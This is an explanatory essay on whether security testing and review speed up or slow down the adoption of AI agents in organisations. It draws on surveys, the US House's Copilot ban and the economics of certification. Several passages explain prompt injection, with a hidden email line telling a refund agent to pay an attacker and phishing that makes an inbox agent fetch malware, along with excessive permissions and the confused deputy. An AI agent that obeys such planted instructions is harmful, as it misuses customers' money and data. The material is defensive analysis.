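# Does security testing speed up or slow down the adoption of AI in organisations?

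## Security testing, security review and how speed is measured

Many companies and public bodies check the security of an AI system before they let staff or customers use it. Most of these systems run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A growing number are agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as reading files, querying databases or sending messages. An agent that goes wrong can give a bad answer, as a chatbot can, but it can also send a customer's address to a stranger or pay out money.

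People in the field disagree about whether security testing speeds up or slows down the adoption of AI. Defenders argue that it helps adoption because organisations deploy only what somebody has examined. Critics argue that projects wait in a queue to be tested and that agents lose the abilities that made them worth building. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terms, because people use "testing" for several activities and "speed" for several quantities.

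### An agent that answers customer emails

Suppose a retailer builds an agent to answer customer emails. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, writes a reply and issues any refund due. A small team gets a prototype working on old emails within a few weeks. Before it goes into production, meaning live use by staff or customers, other people in the company want to review it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says security, legal, risk, privacy and business teams share this work, and advises organisations to put one person in charge of coordinating them. If the retailer buys the agent from a supplier, the purchasing department is also involved.

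The security staff look mainly for data leakage, prompt injection, excessive permissions and weaknesses in connected software. These closely match the top four risks for language model applications in the 2026 ranking by OWASP, a community project of security practitioners. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists those four as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, "excessive agency" and supply chain risks. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of contributors and research on thousands of real incidents. The project takes sponsorship from industry.

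The agent can read orders, so a tester checks for data leakage by writing in as one customer and trying to get the agent to reveal another customer's address.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. The retailer's agent is badly exposed because anyone can send it an email. An attacker might write an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, then add a line telling the agent to approve a full refund to a new card. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's message as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar attack. The attacker puts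 malicious prompts into phishing emails, and an agent that monitors the inbox downloads malware.

Teams tend to give an agent excessive permissions while building the prototype. A general login to the order database is the quickest way to get the agent working, and nobody narrows the access later. A reviewer will ask whether the agent needs to see every order or only those of the person writing in, and whether it needs to refund any sum or only small ones. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. They also describe the "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted agent with broad permissions to act for them. The agent's actions look legitimate in the logs, so the misuse takes longer to detect.

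The agencies' guide describes a hypothetical case of connected software that closely resembles the retailer's. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and fetches account details. It adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without looking closely at the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker breaks into the component. The agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so it can call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. The organisation has not properly separated this agent from the neighbouring ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves across to them. A test of the language model alone would have found none of these failures, because they all lie in the software and permissions around it.

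### Finding flaws and deciding what to do about them

Security testing means deliberately looking for ways to make a system leak data, misuse its permissions or do harm. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker. Red Hat, a software company that sells tools for red teaming, describes the aim as uncovering weaknesses "before real attackers do". An evaluation is a repeatable test of how well or how safely a system performs, and security tests are one kind. The retailer might keep five hundred emails, fifty of them with hidden instructions, and run the agent on all of them after every change.

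Security review is the organisational process that decides whether a system may go into production. A review can take place without any testing, based only on a questionnaire, a diagram of the system or a supplier's certificate. Organisations also sometimes adopt a system despite a known flaw. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the British government's technology department, DSIT, reports an interview with a medium-sized wholesale or retail business that had bought new customer relationship management software. The software did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The interviewee had pointed this out during the project, "but it still didn't stop us adopting it".

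Legal and compliance checks cover a further set of questions, such as whether the retailer may pass customers' emails to the company that runs the model, how long the emails may be kept, and whether the retailer must tell customers that a machine is writing to them. An agent could pass these checks and still be vulnerable to a malicious email, or the reverse. Yet one committee often handles both security and compliance, and surveys tend to combine them in a single answer option, such as "security and compliance" or "governance". If a data-processing contract delays the retailer's project by two months, such a survey may well record a security delay, even though no one has tested anything.

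The line between security testing and ordinary quality control is also unclear. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, lists four risks for testers to consider: hallucination (confident statements that are false), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Adversarial prompts directly involve an attacker, and data disclosure sometimes does. But hallucination can cause problems without one, as when a retailer's AI agent invents a returns policy.

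Tests also differ in who runs them. The developer of a language model tests it before release, for instance by measuring how often standard prompt injections succeed. Those results are useful to the retailer, but the developer has never seen the retailer's order database, its refund tool or the login that the prototype team handed out. The AI Verify Foundation expects the outside testers in its programme to be able to distinguish testing a model from testing the application built on it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives voluntary guidelines for testing the finished application and draws on tests by more than 30 companies.

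The six agencies' guide advises those who develop and sell agents to red team them in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the working environment). Once an agent is running, the guide advises vendors and operators to carry out regular penetration tests and red team exercises. A retailer that builds its own agent has both sets of duties. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, however, requires Australian government agencies to test that agents stay within their set constraints and access controls, and to re-validate them periodically.

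### Four measures of speed

"Faster adoption" can refer to any of the following:

- time to production, the time from a working prototype to live use;
- the number of projects that reach production;
- the permissions and autonomy that the organisation grants at launch;
- time in useful service, once withdrawals and repairs are counted.

Time to production is the easiest measure to record and probably what most people have in mind when they complain about a slow review. But organisations can calculate it only for projects that launched. If a review were so slow that the longest-delayed teams gave up, the average would still look reasonable because it would exclude them. Only the number of projects reaching production would show the loss, and that number counts a good agent and a dangerous one equally.

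Permissions and autonomy at launch matter because official advice pushes organisations towards restricted deployment, meaning a launch with fewer permissions, less data or less autonomy than the system was built for. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's (2026) summary, Singapore's framework for agents calls for tests before deployment and then a gradual roll-out under continuous monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature", according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

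The six agencies go further and want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. A retailer following this advice might launch an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve. The project would then count as in production, and its time to production may look short, even though the clerk still handles every refund. One small firm in the British survey had adopted only a chatbot on its website, which the interviewee called "very restricted".

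Time in useful service is the hardest to measure, because an organisation has to know when and why it switched a system off and when the system came back. In ISACA's 2026 AI Pulse Poll, only 12% of respondents reported a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. ISACA sells training and certificates in this field, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Even so, organisations with such gaps are unlikely to keep good records of the weeks they lose when they withdraw a system.

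The email agent shows how the measures of speed can give different results. This example uses invented figures and follows two retailers with the same prototype for 52 weeks.

One retailer skips the review and launches after two weeks, with automatic refunds of any size. In week 12 an attacker's email causes the agent to issue a series of refunds. The retailer withdraws the agent and spends 20 weeks rebuilding the refund tool and narrowing the permissions. The other retailer spends ten weeks on testing and review, finds the same flaw, and launches with automatic refunds up to £30 and a clerk handling anything larger.

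| | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Time to production | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Refunds at launch | automatic, any sum | automatic up to £30 |
| Weeks in service, if the attack comes | 30 | 42 |
| Weeks in service, if no attack comes | 50 | 42 |

The review makes the time to production five times as long, but it adds 12 weeks of useful service if the attack comes. If no attack comes, the retailer loses eight weeks and a good part of the automation. The 12-week gain also assumes that the reviewers find the flaw, which is far from certain because agents are hard to test.

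### How common checks before deployment are

The best-known figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and roughly a third had no such process.

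The World Economic Forum asked only whether an organisation had "a process in place" for assessing AI tools before deployment, not what the process involved. An organisation that used a one-page supplier questionnaire could truthfully say yes, so the share that attack their own systems before launch is presumably lower than the share that said yes, perhaps much lower. Red Hat asserts that most organisations skip adversarial testing or do it by hand as the need arises, but offers no data.

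The respondents were also not a cross-section of the economy. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified participants in 92 countries between August and October 2025. Of these, 316 were chief information security officers, who would normally run such a process, and 105 were chief executives. The Forum produced the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. The comparison with the previous year is even less reliable. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 participants, so some of the rise from 37% to 64% may reflect a difference in who answered.

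The figure is much lower in British official statistics. The research firm Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses for DSIT between August and December 2025. Of those using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had security practices or processes to manage AI's risks. Another 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans.

The two surveys contradict each other less than they appear to, because they cover different kinds of organisation. More than half of the British businesses interviewed were micro businesses, many of which have no one in an IT role looking after security, and the 24% is a share of a group that includes firms only considering AI. The Forum's figure is better read as describing organisations that have a security chief to answer the survey, while the British figure is closer to the ordinary firm. Both surveys predate much of the past year's spread of AI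 agents.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

"Does security testing help adoption?" can mean two things. One is whether an organisation needs some review before it will put a system such as the email agent into production and keep it there. The other is whether doing more testing than it already does speeds up or slows down adoption.

Security review can be necessary for AI adoption even if more of it slows adoption down. The World Economic Forum comes close to this view when it calls for robust guardrails and continuous monitoring but adds that "too many controls can create friction". For example, a retailer's board might refuse to let any AI agent handle refunds until someone has tried to trick it, but an eighth week of testing might delay the launch without finding anything the first two weeks had missed.

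Evidence on one question is often used to answer the other. A poll in which executives say they will not deploy without assurance is evidence about whether some review is necessary, but it gives no reason to think that more testing would lead to more deployments. A survey in which teams report long waits measures how much review delayed production, but it does not show how long their systems would have lasted without that review.

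## The case that testing makes adoption possible

Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, said at the company's AI Summit on 3 February 2026 that security was for the first time "becoming a prerequisite for adoption". Companies used to trade security off against productivity, he said, but with AI "if people don't trust these systems, they will never use them". TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments* also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who shared the stage, admitted he had been naive about how quickly companies would take up AI. Altman said nobody yet had a great answer to balancing data security against usefulness.

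Cisco sells networking equipment and security software, so it benefits financially if companies accept Patel's argument. A week after the summit, Cisco (2026) announced products for protecting agents, and Patel repeated the argument in the press release. He went further in a security conference interview that appears in Futurum Group's *Cisco*, calling security "an accelerant to adoption". CXM World's *Cisco Security Updates Address 'Top Barrier' to AI Agent Adoption* reports that 85% of the large customers Cisco surveyed were experimenting with agents and 5% had put them into production. These figures do not show that security causes the gap. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, offered another explanation at the same summit: many companies had started prototypes without deciding what would count as success.

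Public bodies with no security products to sell make a similar argument. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warned in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026) that security problems could make agents less reliable and less useful, "stymieing widespread adoption". It also asked how far such problems were already a barrier, though this was not among the questions it prioritised for busy respondents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that security concerns hold adoption back.

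The commenters chose to take part, and many have a stake in the answer. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* lists Amazon and Microsoft among them, and summarises Amazon's view of constraints on agents as "enabling infrastructure". The British government makes a similar argument in its papers on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and reporting on them. In a 2025 roadmap, DSIT, the government's technology department, presented independent checks as a way to build the trust that adoption needs. DSIT also has some stake in the answer, because it hopes Britain will build a large assurance industry.

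These statements are all about security or trust, so they support the case for testing only indirectly. People often trust software that nobody has tested. Organisations also adopt software they know to be weak, as did the British firm that bought a customer system without multi-factor authentication. Defenders of testing therefore need to explain how testing leads to deployment. They can point to four ways: a test gives an approver grounds to approve a system, a good record leads organisations to give a system more users and permissions, early tests find flaws while they are cheap to fix, and test results help buyers tell safe suppliers from unsafe ones.

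### Grounds for saying yes

The person who approves an AI system usually gets little credit if it works and a lot of blame if it leaks customers' data. Without evidence, it is safer for them to refuse or delay. A test result makes approval less risky for them by giving them something to rely on and to show others later.

Testing can make adoption possible when it brings the risk of a serious flaw within the approver's limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 agents come up for approval and 20 have a serious flaw. The approver accepts at most a 5% chance of such a flaw, so without testing she refuses all 100. Testers then use a method that finds 80% of serious flaws and raises no false alarms. They catch 16 of the flawed agents and pass the other 84. Four of those 84 (4.8%) are still flawed, so the approver can accept them all.

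The result depends heavily on how many flaws the test finds and how much risk the approver accepts. If the test found only 70% of flaws, six of the 86 agents that passed, or 7%, would be flawed, and she would still refuse them. An approver who accepted a 25% chance of a flaw would have approved all 100 agents without a test. In that organisation, testing can only delay launches and hold back the 16 agents that fail, at least until somebody repairs them.

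The US House of Representatives is the best-documented case of an organisation that refused an AI product on security grounds and later accepted it. In March 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Catherine Szpindor, the House's chief administrative officer, had told congressional offices that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, was "unauthorized for House use". Her cybersecurity staff thought it might leak House data to unapproved cloud services. Her office removed Copilot from all House Windows computers and blocked it.

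The ban covered the commercial version. Five days later, Szpindor told staff that her office planned to review a version for government users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). In September 2025, nearly 18 months after the ban, the House announced that it would adopt Copilot, with up to 6,000 licences for a year.

Several things had changed since the 2024 objection, which was about where House data would go. One was that the House now had an agreement with Microsoft for M365 Copilot, which can connect to a user's email and files. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) quotes the House's promise of "heightened legal and data protections". Gizmodo said it was unclear what this meant.

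The House had also written rules for using AI. The Committee on House Administration (2024) found that at the start of 2023 there was "widespread hesitation" in the legislative branch about which AI governance framework to rely on. In September 2024 the House adopted its first AI policy, which set up a way to submit new uses of AI and sort them by risk, with a fast track for some. Even with this policy in place, Copilot was still under consideration when NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported on it after the committee's final report.

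Staff had also gained experience through trials. In June 2023 the House gave 200 staffers licences for one AI tool in return for reports on how they used it, and it collected more than 200 uses. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) describes a working group that tried ChatGPT with dozens of offices. Technical staff began testing Copilot itself in June 2025, and the House announced its adoption before those tests were due to end in November.

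The final factors were price and politics. AI companies had begun offering their products to the US government for a dollar, and the Speaker's office said it was discussing that price with Microsoft. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, presented the launch as part of winning "the AI race".

The House has not published its test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tests contributed. A contract and a suitable place to store the data could have met the original objection without anyone attacking the product. The case is good evidence that a security objection can stop an AI product completely and that an organisation can later drop the objection, but it is weaker evidence for the role of testing. Critics of testing can also cite the case, because the House went without the product for a year and a half.

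### More users and more permissions

Approval often begins with a restricted deployment. While a clerk still approves the email agent's refunds, the retailer can count how often the clerk corrects them. If the clerk corrects few over several thousand emails, the retailer has a reason to let the agent pay small refunds by itself. The retailer could not have had this evidence before launch. But thousands of ordinary emails may not include a single attack, so the retailer would still need testers to send some.

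Both chambers of Congress have expanded access to AI tools in steps. Members heard at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 that 150 Member offices had Copilot licences and that every office would have access in January. The Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records that the House released a secure AI chatbot to all staff in June 2026 "following a successful pilot". The office does not name the chatbot or explain what made the pilot a success.

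In 2023 the Senate allowed staff to use three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that it has since cleared Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official Senate data. They are the first tools to reach the upper level of a two-level risk framework that the Senate set up in October 2025. In the Senate, Copilot still cannot search a user's email or shared folders and can use only what the user gives it.

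Defenders of testing would predict this sequence, but the Senate keeps its criteria private. It may have acted because of test results, because Copilot runs in Microsoft's government cloud, or because staff wanted it. Approval also depends on which institution is deciding. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the House has approved Anthropic's Claude and the Senate has not, although the product is presumably much the same in both chambers.

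What staff do with AI can also differ from what they are formally permitted to do. One congressional aide told The Washington Post (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that Claude runs his office's communications budget. He knew that staff were not supposed to put constituents' data into AI, but said of the rules, "I don't know all of them". An organisation that widens access in careful steps benefits less from that caution if staff do not know what is currently allowed.

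### Fixing flaws while it is cheap

Testing can also save time by finding a flaw before anything depends on it. The retailer's developers can reduce the permissions on the prototype's database login in an afternoon. Six months after launch, the billing software may rely on the same login, the clerks who used to handle refunds may have moved to other jobs, and customers will expect their money within minutes. The developers then have to repair the agent while people are using it, or switch it off.

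Some security failures cause permanent damage. A company cannot take back an address that its agent has sent to a stranger. Ordinary software carries a similar risk. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Ken Ward (2025), who directs the House's digital service, told a subcommittee that one supplier's technical limitations had caused a Member to lose all constituent records permanently. He used the loss to explain why the House vets suppliers so strictly, but conceded that the strict system has left constituents' data with a very small pool of suppliers, which "limits innovation".

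The argument for early testing is stronger when it rests on preventing leaked data, stolen money and withdrawn systems than on saving programmers' hours. Software engineers have long said that a flaw costs many times more to fix after release than during design, and some put the ratio at a hundred to one, but the evidence for this claim is weaker than its popularity suggests. Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and found no consistent sign that problems took longer to fix if developers left them until later. However, they measured developers' time, not the harm to users in the meantime, and the projects were not AI agents.

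Early testing also helps only if the team can act on what it finds. Flaws found in the week before launch are hard to fix because the team has already built everything else around them. Some organisations seem to be making decisions earlier. Black Duck, which sells software security tools, assessed 111 organisations and found a 12% rise in the number of teams that rank risks to decide where code written by language models may be used, but it did not measure whether those teams finished sooner.

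### Telling safe suppliers from unsafe ones

Most organisations buy their AI systems, and a buyer can rarely see how carefully a supplier has built an agent. The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Only the seller knows whether a car is sound, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and in the extreme case only bad cars, or "lemons", are left.

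Something similar could happen with agents. Suppose careful suppliers spend £100,000 to build and secure an agent, and careless ones spend £60,000. A buyer would pay up to £120,000 for a safe agent and £70,000 for an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart. If half the suppliers are careful, the buyer will pay at most £95,000, the average of the two values. Careful suppliers would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise this and offer at most £70,000. Only unsafe agents are then sold, even though a safe one would be worth £20,000 more to the buyer than it costs the supplier.

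A reliable test would bring them back, provided it costs less than £20,000 per sale and careless suppliers fail it. In this model, testing increases adoption, and the agents that people adopt are safer.

The problem may be worse for agents than for cars, because the owner of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, whereas an agent can leak data for months without the buyer noticing. Careless suppliers may therefore keep their reputations. But buyers have other remedies, such as warranties, references from earlier customers and trial periods, and a large buyer can run its own tests.

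In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 98% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said that controls on agents would affect whether they renewed software contracts, but only 17% called such controls a significant requirement. The rest described them as a positive influence. Okta sells software for managing logins and permissions and commissioned the survey partly to promote a technical standard for connecting agents to applications.

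Several certification schemes now exist to provide the missing information. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify the organisation's policies and procedures without attacking any of its agents. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to what Akerlof's buyer needs because it applies to the agents themselves. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the supplier's controls, and testers attack the agent at least every three months.

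The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for certified agents. Other firms, such as the reinsurer Munich Re and the Canadian start-up Armilla, offer cover against AI systems that perform badly. An insurer that approves a dangerous agent stands to lose its own money, so it has more reason to be strict than a certifier that collects a fee and bears none of the loss. Buyers still have to read the policy, because cover that has a low limit or excludes prompt injection is little evidence that the agent can withstand an attack.

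### When a certificate carries no information

A certificate helps the buyer only if safe suppliers are more likely to hold one than unsafe suppliers. Suppose that 80 of 100 suppliers are safe. If half of the safe ones and half of the unsafe ones obtain a certificate, the buyer learns nothing, because 80% of certified suppliers are safe and so are 80% of the others. A certificate can even mislead the buyer, because careless suppliers may want it more, since they have more to hide and less reputation to rely on. If 15 of the 20 unsafe suppliers get one but only 30 of the 80 safe ones do, two thirds of certified suppliers are safe, compared with 91% of uncertified ones.

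Benjamin Edelman found this pattern on the web. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, which he first presented in 2006, checked websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor downloaded programs from websites and signed up for their mailing lists to see which ones sent spam or unwanted software. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman blamed lax checks, which let in the sites that gained most from looking respectable.

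Edelman's own data suggest that certificates fail when they are too easy to get, and that a demanding scheme can avoid the problem. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a rival of TRUSTe that checked applicants more strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than average. A site could also deserve its TRUSTe seal and still get a bad rating, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and unwanted software. This is a weaker defence, since many visitors presumably took the seal as a general sign of honesty.

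Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain security and privacy certifications, and its customers include AI start-ups. In March 2026 an anonymous writer on the publishing platform Substack accused it of misleading hundreds of customers about whether they complied with the rules. The writer alleged that Delve supplied made-up evidence, such as records of meetings that never took place, and worked with auditors who approved reports with little scrutiny.

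Delve denied the accusations. It said that it does not issue compliance reports, and that independent, licensed auditors write them and reach their own conclusions. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. In response to the accusation of made-up evidence, Delve said that it gives customers templates to help them document their work, as its competitors do, and that the writer had mistaken drafts for finished evidence.

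If the accusations are true, buyers relied on certificates with little evidence behind them. Even if Delve's account is right, a certificate's value depends on how thoroughly the auditor checks what the customer has filled in, which a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone. In either case, the supplier pays for the audit and would like to pass quickly. The obvious remedy is for buyers to ask for the test report itself, including the version of the agent, the attacks tried and the number that succeeded. AIUC-1's frequent testing and the insurer's exposure to losses are also meant to keep certifiers honest, but neither has much of a track record yet.

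### Needing approval and needing more tests

The strongest part of the case is that some organisations will not deploy an AI system until somebody approves its security. This was true in the House, where Szpindor's office blocked Copilot on staff computers. More checking there would not necessarily bring more deployment. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, told a House subcommittee that all technology submissions go through the same assessment whatever their risk, and that waits of more than a year "are not uncommon" (Wilson, 2026, *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). She wants lighter checks for low-risk tools and full review for those that handle sensitive data.

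Databricks, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the research firm Gartner have published figures that link evaluation or governance with better results from AI. The link could exist because well-run organisations are more likely both to evaluate or govern their AI and to get good results from it.

After the first test, the approver with 100 agents approved 84, each with a 4.8% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose that testers examine those 84 again and find 80% of the remaining flaws. They catch about three more, and the chance of a flaw in each of the other 81 falls to 1%. The second test makes the company safer, but it does not increase deployment, because the approver was already satisfied with all 84. It delays every launch and stops about three.

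If the same agents made large payments, the approver might insist on a chance of no more than 1%. She would then refuse all of them after the first test and approve 81 after the second. Extra testing increases deployment when it shows that a system meets a limit it had not met before, which is more likely for agents with access to money or sensitive data than for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. The calculation also assumes that the second test is good at finding what the first one missed. If both teams try the same attacks, they will probably miss the same flaws, and the approver will have no more reason than before to let the agents make payments.

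## The case that security review slows deployment

The most detailed figures on how long AI projects wait for review come from an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports that 82.9% agreed with a statement that "data security or compliance reviews" had delayed AI projects on their way into production. When asked to pick the main bottlenecks from a list, 55.3% chose security reviews.

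Protegrity, which sells data protection software, commissioned the survey. In its press release, Protegrity (2026) calls the result independent research. Some questions served the sponsor fairly directly. For example, EMA asked how valuable respondents would find a product offering "AI-ready data without roadblocks", and 91.5% said very or extremely valuable.

### How long projects wait

The 126 respondents who agreed with the statement also gave the length of the delay. The numbers of organisations below follow from EMA's percentages.

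| Delay | Share | Organisations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Weeks | 28.6% | 36 | 42 |
| One to three months | 37.3% | 47 | 89 |
| Four to six months | 22.2% | 28 | 117 |
| Seven to twelve months | 4.8% | 6 | 123 |
| More than twelve months | 2.4% | 3 | 126 |

The median delay is about two months. Of the 126 organisations, 42 waited only days or weeks. The median, at position 63, is therefore 21 places into the next group of 47, or 45% of the way through it. If delays in that group are spread evenly between one and three months, the median is 1 + 0.45 × 2, or 1.9 months. If the group extends to four months, the median is 2.3 months.

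This leaves out the 26 respondents who disagreed or were neutral. If none of them had a delay, the median for the whole sample would fall to about 1.3 months. Only nine organisations reported a delay of more than six months.

Two months is close to the eight weeks between the two retailers in the invented example of the email agent. In that example, the review was worth doing only if an attack came. EMA has no figures on attacks or withdrawals, so its survey covers only the downside of review.

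Some evidence of delay comes from GAO, which audits the US government for Congress and has no product to sell. In 2025 it reported on the use of generative AI at 12 federal agencies. Officials at three of them (the General Services Administration, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs) described delays in buying AI products, which they attributed to the time it takes to get an authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services. Officials at five agencies also said that strict data security requirements might prevent some generative AI research.

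GAO does not say how long the delays lasted, and officials who must follow a rule may exaggerate the trouble it causes. Still, these officials named a specific security process, so their complaint is easier to interpret than agreement with a general statement about reviews.

### Agents that launch with fewer abilities

Critics of review also object that security concerns lead organisations to limit the agents they deploy, which time to production does not measure. When EMA asked whether organisations had deployed agents in a "diminished" state because of security concerns, 42.8% said this happened frequently in high-value projects, and another 38.8% said it happened occasionally.

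The retailer's email agent shows why this could be expensive. The business case probably assumed that the agent would handle refunds without a clerk. If the reviewers insist that a clerk approve every refund, the retailer still pays for the model, the software around it and the months of development, as well as the clerk. Steffen argues that many companies calculated the return on an agent with full access and then launched one with some of its tools switched off.

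A good reply is that a restriction may be the most useful result of a review. Suppose the retailer issues 1,000 refunds a week and 900 of them are for £30 or less. A £30 limit on automatic refunds leaves the clerk with 100 cases, so the agent keeps 90% of the work. An attacker who could previously have taken £1,000 with one email now needs 34 successful refunds, which somebody is more likely to notice. This agent would count as diminished under EMA's question, but the retailer may well be better off with it than with the agent it first designed.

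Even companies that publicise the slowdown make this point. Apono, whose survey of security leaders appears later in this section, sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. Writing for Apono in *Agentic AI Risk Survey*, Avner (2026) argues that an agent should get the minimum access for a task and lose it afterwards. He considers caution "responsible" until companies can arrange that. The six cyber security agencies would presumably agree, since their guide recommends low-risk uses and human approval.

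However, not every restriction results from careful judgement. Steffen also describes permissions that companies cut because the review ran out of time, and tools they disabled because nobody could clear the agent's access to the data. In these cases, a bad review deprives the organisation of part of the agent without establishing whether that part was dangerous. EMA did not ask respondents which kind of restriction they meant, so the 42.8% includes both.

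Another problem is that respondents who rarely saw restricted agents had to choose "Rarely; our security review process is highly streamlined". An organisation might rarely restrict its agents because it builds only harmless ones or hardly reviews them, but EMA offered no answer for either case. The remaining option was for organisations that had not yet tried to deploy agents with access to their systems. The white paper also combines the "occasionally" and "frequent" groups to conclude that more than 80% of organisations are "regularly" delivering less than they built, although the "occasionally" group did not say that.

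Steffen says that governance is holding capable agents back, but he also says that 69% of organisations run agents that can write to databases or call outside software, with protections designed for human users. If those protections are as inadequate as he believes, the reviewers who restricted the agents had good reason to do so. Better data protection, which Protegrity sells, would solve both problems.

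### Out of date by launch

A delay may matter more for AI than for other software because the technology changes quickly. Steffen argues that a system held up for four months "may arrive obsolete", because the team built it around the abilities and prices of models that newer ones have since overtaken.

A team building an email agent chooses a model and designs around its weaknesses. It might split each reply into several steps because the model makes mistakes when it does everything at once, and it estimates the cost per email from the current price. Four months later, a newer model may write the whole reply in one step for less money. If the team launches the old version, its agent will be worse than that of a rival that starts with the newer model. If it switches, some of the security tests no longer apply, and the reviewers may want to see the system again. If the review is slow enough,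 this could happen repeatedly and delay the launch for a long time.

How much a company loses from a delay depends on whether the date it will replace the agent is fixed. If it is, every month of delay is a month of use lost. Two months is less than 2% of the life of an accounting system that lasts ten years, but it is a sixth of the life of an agent that the company will replace in a year, and a third if the company will replace it in six months. If the agent would instead run for a year from whatever day it launched, the delay mostly postpones the benefit.

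The retailer could also keep much of its work if it changed models, because the connection to the order database, the narrower login and the £30 limit do not depend on which model writes the replies. A system launched without review would become outdated just as fast, so its owners would soon be replacing the model in a live agent. The argument is strongest for products whose main advantage is being first with a new ability, and weaker for an internal agent that sorts invoices.

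EMA did not ask whether any delayed system had gone out of date, so this part of the case rests on reasoning, though the reasoning is plausible. The same pace of change also affects reviewers. Officials at the General Services Administration told GAO that new developments in generative AI might outpace their ability to keep policies on its use up to date. A team that waits a long time for approval may find reviewers applying rules written for an earlier kind of tool.

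### Who answers for the lost time

Critics also argue that the incentives of the person approving a deployment could make reviews take longer than they should. In 47.4% of the organisations EMA surveyed, the chief information security officer approves AI deployments into production. That officer answers for a breach, while the losses from a late launch usually fall on another department and often go unrecorded. Steffen calls the arrangement a rational response to risk but adds that a process run by someone whose job is to be cautious will produce cautious decisions.

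This can lead to too much review. Suppose, using invented figures, that another week of testing would cost the retailer £5,000 in savings from the agent and lower the chance of a £200,000 breach by one percentage point, which is worth £2,000. The retailer should launch now. But the security chief would be blamed for a breach and bears none of the £5,000 cost, so she benefits from the extra week and from any further week that reduces the risk at all.

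Giving the decision to the project team would not fix this, because the team has the opposite bias. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may consider the £5,000 loss from a delay but ignore the possible loss from a breach. He would then skip the extra week even if it lowered the risk of a breach by ten percentage points, which would be worth £20,000 to the company. The incentive problem is solved only if the person who decides is accountable for both losses.

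Security chiefs seem to feel more pressure about harm than about delay. Proofpoint, which sells security software, surveyed 1,600 of them, and nearly eight in ten said their boards put excessive pressure on them over matters such as operational disruption, data loss and damage to reputation, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

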